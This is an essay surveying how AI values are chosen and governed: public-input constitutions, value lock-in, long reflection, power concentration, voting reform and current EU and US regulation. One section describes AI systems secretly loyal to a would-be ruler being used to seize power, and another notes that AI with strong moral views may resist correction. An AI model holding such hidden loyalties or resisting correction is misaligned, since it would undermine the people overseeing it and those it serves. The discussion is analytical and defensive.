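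In a 2025 paper, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three methods now used to shape an AI's values: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions. According to a summary by MINT, a research group that studies the ethics of AI, they argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the AI's answer is right, or makes it politically legitimate.

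A company could instead ask experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares the case for letting affected people choose with the case for deferring to experts on ethics. A doctor knows better than most voters what a sleepless night does to the lonely man. But it is much less clear that anyone is an expert on how far his health should outweigh his freedom, so experts seem more useful for informing the vote than for replacing it.

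Having an AI imagine what affected people would say might be easier than asking them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a recent proposal for an AI to anticipate these people's objections before it acts. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work influenced the proposal, wanted the real people to take part. Simulations by language models still fall short of the standards for fair deliberation on contested moral questions, and imagined people cannot complain that the AI has misunderstood them. Somebody will always have to imagine the objections of chickens and future generations, though, because they cannot take part themselves.

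### Two trials of public input

Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, have tried to put a fair process into practice. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

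Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", and participants contributed 1,127. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or beside the point, 275 were left. The software then sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and gave each statement a score:

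score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 600 people and group B has 400. If 75% of each group supports a statement, 750 people support it and it scores 0.56. If 95% of group A and 45% of group B support it, the total is still 750, but the score falls to 0.43. A statement that one group dislikes therefore scores lower than one with the same total support spread evenly. A statement reaches the researchers' cut-off of 0.723 if about 85% of each group supports it.

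About half the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two copies of the same model, one on each constitution.

The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine measures. Raters slightly favoured the other model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Asking the public therefore does not seem to have made the model much worse. But the researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, so the trial is weaker evidence about whether the public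 got what it asked for.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when it talks to people who rejected them. The scoring rule weakens this objection, since 85% support in each group is far more than a bare majority, but a small minority within both groups could still lose every time.

High scores can also hide disagreement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the process found support for statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". Nearly everyone can agree with that because each person can interpret it differently. Some of the more specific proposals contradicted one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes one participant who wanted AI to accept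 people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another who did not want it trained on "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Huang and colleagues left the model to deal with any remaining conflicts.

Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute tried to avoid vague agreement by asking about particular situations. In their moral graph trial, they asked about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who refuses to do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, and 97% of participants ended up with a description of a value. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

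To help participants judge which of two values was wiser, GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one to the other. An algorithm then used these judgements to rank the values, much as a search engine uses links to rank pages. If one person judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements. In 60 conversations with people who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose towards the top under this method but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one example, but it is encouraging because the method found a value common among people with relevant experience without anyone first deciding who the experts were.

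The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. This is only weak evidence that people's views about wisdom rarely form cycles like the one in the 100 voters' rankings, because 100 links cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, and many possible conflicts never came up. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a story about the opposite change might have persuaded people too. Repeating the trial with stories in both directions would show how much the result depends on the stories. The researchers admit that their method is vulnerable to the model's biases.

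### Who writes the rules now

Anthropic decides what Claude's constitution contains. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle about disability rights from its research with the public. According to a forum post called *Constitutional AI Alignment*, the current constitution leaked in November 2025, before Anthropic had published it. OpenAI likewise writes its own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the document in response, but it chose which suggestions to adopt.

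Publishing these documents is better than keeping them secret, because outsiders can criticise them and notice when they change, but it still gives the public much less say than lawmaking does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that citizens of democracies can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, while most alignment methods offer them nothing comparable. It proposes that AI should take more of its values from the law, because legitimate institutions make the law.

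Law would be a better source of values than a company's opinion on many questions, such as whether an AI may help to hide fees from borrowers. It is a poor source where it may be badly wrong. Most countries permit factory farming, and few laws cover digital minds. Law also doesn't settle personal choices, such as whether the lonely man should go to bed.

Even a constitution that everyone helped to write would leave a great deal of discretion to whoever applies it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. He cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training, the principles conflict or do not favour either answer. If the constitution tells the AI to respect people's choices and also to protect their health, the company's training determines in practice which takes priority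 when the two conflict. The public would therefore need a say in writing the principles and also a way to challenge how the AI applies them, which courts of appeal provide for laws but no chatbot has.

### How values could become permanent

Some decisions about AI could last much longer than a mistake in a chatbot's constitution, which may last only until the next version. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if people could not predict its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The definition includes states that someone could still change, so if a ruler could free his subjects but will never want to, their position is locked in just as firmly as if he could not.

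Forethought argues that the future could be more stable than the past because technology may remove the causes of earlier change. On its account, empires fell, and religions and constitutions changed or disappeared, because rulers died, they could not control what their successors wanted, and nobody could build an institution that would reliably carry out its founders' wishes.

Forethought describes how a government that dominated the world could make a constitution last. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then put that AI in charge of the police and the army, which would also be made up of AI systems and robots. It would keep copies of the AI in several places, in case someone destroyed one. Whenever the working version learned something new, the government could load the original and check that the two still agreed, much like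 bringing back the framers of the American constitution to ask them what they meant.

Other technologies could have similar effects. A dictator who could copy his mind would not need an heir, and could fill the army with copies of himself. Parents or companies who could choose the next generation's values might give it their own, so that each generation no longer questioned the last. People might also alter their own minds so that they could not doubt a religion or a political party.

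Lock-in is not certain, because the founders' AI would have to apply its constitution to cases they never imagined, and copies of it could disagree. As Carlsmith argues, rivals might also keep everyone's values shifting. But the technologies for lock-in do not all have to exist at once. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenched power turns into a longer one. For example, a world government that could hold on to power for only ten years might use that time to develop better surveillance, which could keep it in power for another fifty. It might then use those fifty years to develop an AI that could serve it indefinitely.

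### Waiting before deciding

It makes sense to think longer before making a decision that may be permanent. One proposal is a "long reflection", a period in which the risk of disaster is low, nothing is urgent, and people are free to work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. MacAskill's broader idea of viatopia is a state from which people would probably go on to a very good future. A long reflection would be one example, and a bargain that divided the universe between people with different values would be another.

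This is attractive because people can agree on the next step without agreeing on the final goal. A Buddhist, a utilitarian and a libertarian may want different futures, but all three have reason to avoid a nuclear war or a dictator who shares none of their views. They also have reason to want more time if they expect debate to favor their view.

Waiting has its own risks. Suppose a world assembly has to decide permanently whether digital minds are property or citizens. The right answer is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, and the assembly is 60% sure which is right. If it decides now, it gets 60 on average. If it waits twenty years, it becomes 90% sure and gets 85 on average, after subtracting 5 for the delay. But suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody seizes power during those years and the result is worth nothing. The average falls to 0.7 × 85, or about 60, which is roughly the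 same as deciding now. A long reflection is therefore worth much more if people first make it hard for anyone to take over. Someone would also have to stop impatient people from settling the question themselves, for example by creating billions of digital workers.

### Measures that spread power

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) puts the concentration of power near the top of its list, drawing on work about how AI could make coups easier. A general who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers to obey him. He would need far fewer if AI systems ran the army and were loyal to him, either openly or in a way nobody else could detect. A small group with sole access to advanced AI could also plan a coup better than its opponents could plan to stop it.

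Governments and companies could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and they could test it for hidden loyalties. They could make security strict enough that even a chief executive had limited access to the most powerful systems. An army could buy its AI from several suppliers, so that if one switched sides it would not control all of the army's AI, and more than one branch of government could oversee how the army used it. None of these steps depends on a particular view of what is good, except that nobody should seize power by force.

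The same concern applies to whoever builds superintelligence. If its builders control systems that do nearly all the world's work, their board could become something like a world government without anyone having voted for it. MacAskill therefore prefers a project run by several countries, or by one country in which power is well spread. He thinks it may be possible to persuade a leading country to share, because AI could create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80% of it would be much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This argument works less well on a leader who wants power more than wealth.

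Another measure is to give major laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison objected that property rights would lapse too, and that people would fight over them. A more modest version worked for Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Several countries set it up under an interim agreement. They began negotiating a permanent one five years later, and it took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill thinks expiry dates are especially suitable for rules on the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space, where people do not yet know enough to decide well. If AI makes society change faster, a law could expire after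 a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

Space matters because almost all the resources people could ever use are there. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without using force. MacAskill suggests that new treaties and laws include a clause making claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would oppose such a clause today, because hardly anyone expects to need it soon.

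He also recommends better voting methods, such as approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, and the Schulze method, which can produce a winner even when the majorities form a cycle. In the chatbot vote, the Schulze method would in effect drop the narrowest majority, the 60 who preferred stopping to talking, so talking would win. Advising would win under approval voting if each of the two larger groups marked its top two options and the smallest marked only stopping. Both methods are probably better than counting first choices, but people who adopt one still have to decide which kind of fairness they want. Such reforms are hard to pass because whoever won under the old method may lose under the new one.

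Finally, MacAskill wants AI systems with good values of their own, partly so that they give better advice, much as an honest adviser to a president would sometimes argue with her. He doubts that companies will build AI that is truly open-minded about morality, because they want predictable answers that cause no scandal. He also grants that AI with strong moral views might be harder for people to correct.

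MacAskill says that nobody has closely examined the ideas on this list, and he expects many of them to turn out to be mistaken or even harmful. Most of them would keep options open, and few would make anyone's life better next year. It is reasonable to leave that second task to other work, but it means a society could adopt the entire list and still have many lonely people talking to chatbots that flatter them.

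### Whether one wise ruler would do better

MacAskill also gives an argument for concentrating power. If the value of the future is a product of several factors, as it is in his essay with Moorhouse, a single mistake can ruin it, so it helps if whoever makes one decision well also makes the others well. Suppose five bodies each make one important decision independently, with an 80% chance of getting it right. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Now suppose a single ruler makes all five decisions. She has a 50% chance of being wise, and gets everything right if she is and everything wrong if she isn't. She is less likely than the separate bodies to get any given decision right, but more likely to get all five right.

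The same ruler also has a 50% chance of getting everything wrong, while all five bodies would fail together only about one time in 3,000. If four good decisions out of five are still worth a lot, or if people can correct the fifth later, the separate bodies do better. They might also learn from one another, which would give them some of the ruler's advantage.

MacAskill would rather see people with different moral views keep some power, argue with one another, and trade where they still disagree. He doesn't recommend a ruler, warning that people who gather power for good purposes may use it differently once they have it, and that we may misjudge who is responsible enough to trust.

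Laukkonen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they worry about paternalism. They propose "polycentric" governance, with many legitimate centres of oversight. Communities could adapt an AI to their own values, public bodies could write constitutions for it, and independent auditors could check it. Firms could sell services that sit between a model and its users, so that people who disliked a chatbot's moral outlook could change it and keep using the same model.

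Letting communities decide separately suits questions whose effects stay mostly within each community. One town's schools could use an AI tutor that refuses to give answers, another's could use one that gives them after three attempts, and parents could compare the results after a few years. But if each country decided separately whether companies may own digital minds that can suffer, companies could move their computers to the country with the weakest rules. Questions like this need a common minimum standard, which somebody has to enforce everywhere.

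### What governments have done so far

Existing rules deal mostly with harm. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December 2026 these powers were four months old, and it was too early to tell whether they would change what companies built. The Act's definition of serious risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so officials could use the Act against some abuses of power, but it does not limit how much power a company may acquire.

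Two California acts took effect in January 2026. One requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who warn about serious dangers. These protections also help guard against abuses of power, because a secret plan to misuse AI is harder to carry out if an engineer can safely report it. The other act covers companion chatbots and comes closest to addressing the lonely man's problem. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a child, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours, but the act doesn't require this for adults.

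Illinois's audit law also deals mainly with harm. Audits can reveal that a company ignores its own safety rules, but a company could pass every audit while becoming more powerful than the state that required them. The voluntary White House accord also relies on audits and internal controls, and in early December officials still had no way to enforce them.

None of these measures is mainly about flourishing. This is partly good, because most people do not want a government to tell them how to live, and laws against harm are easier to agree on. But a law could help without choosing a view of the good life. It could require the largest companies to let independent researchers study, with users' consent, whether those users become lonelier or more capable over a year. Users could then draw their own conclusions. The larger gap is in limits on power. Existing rules fall well short of what MacAskill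 proposes, and waiting may make such limits harder to pass.

### The risks of designing institutions

People who distrust design have good reasons. Planners seldom know enough, for the reasons Hayek gave about prices. Officials in charge of human flourishing would have to guess what suits millions of people they had never met. Those with the most to gain also have the most reason to influence the design. If an agency could halt any AI project in the world, a company might try to control it to stop its rivals' projects, or a president might do so to stop those of his critics. Mistakes may also outlast the people who made them, particularly if an AI enforces the rules.

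Supporters reply that plural, temporary institutions reduce all three dangers. If many places try different rules, people learn things that no planner knew. Someone who wants to control the rules has to win over many bodies instead of one. If the rules expire, a mistake lasts only until the next vote.

The reply deals best with the problem of ignorance, provided that results appear in time to be used. A town can learn within a few years whether an AI tutor helps its pupils, but it may take decades to learn how growing up with AI friends affects people. By then every town may have made the same mistake.

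Having several regulators can make capture harder or easier, depending on whether a company needs approval from all of them or only one. Suppose there are five regulators, and a company has a 20% chance of capturing each, independently of the others. If it needs approval from all five, its chance of capturing them all is about 0.03%, far below the 20% it would have with a single regulator. If it can choose its regulator, it needs to capture only one, and its chance rises to about 67%. Requiring approval from all five has a drawback, because one captured or overcautious regulator can then block something useful. And if the same company funds all five, its chances of capturing them are no longer independent.

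Expiry dates have a similar weakness, because good rules expire too. A law that protected digital minds for twenty years might lapse just when their owners had become rich enough to block its renewal. Two rival countries that had agreed not to build a dangerous weapon would start preparing to build it as the treaty neared its end. A future government could also abolish the rule that laws must expire. So people who want an open future have to make a few things hard to change, such as regular elections and a ban on using AI to seize power. Democratic constitutions already work this way, protecting a few rules while letting any new majority repeal the far more numerous ordinary laws.

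This arrangement reduces the dangers of design but does not remove them, because the protected rules may contain a mistake. It is still easier to defend than a detailed plan for the good life, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can see why they might need those few rules. Designing nothing would not avoid the danger either. MacAskill expects that without an agreement on space, the first country or company to reach its resources will keep them, and those who come later may find that as hard to undo as any constitution.
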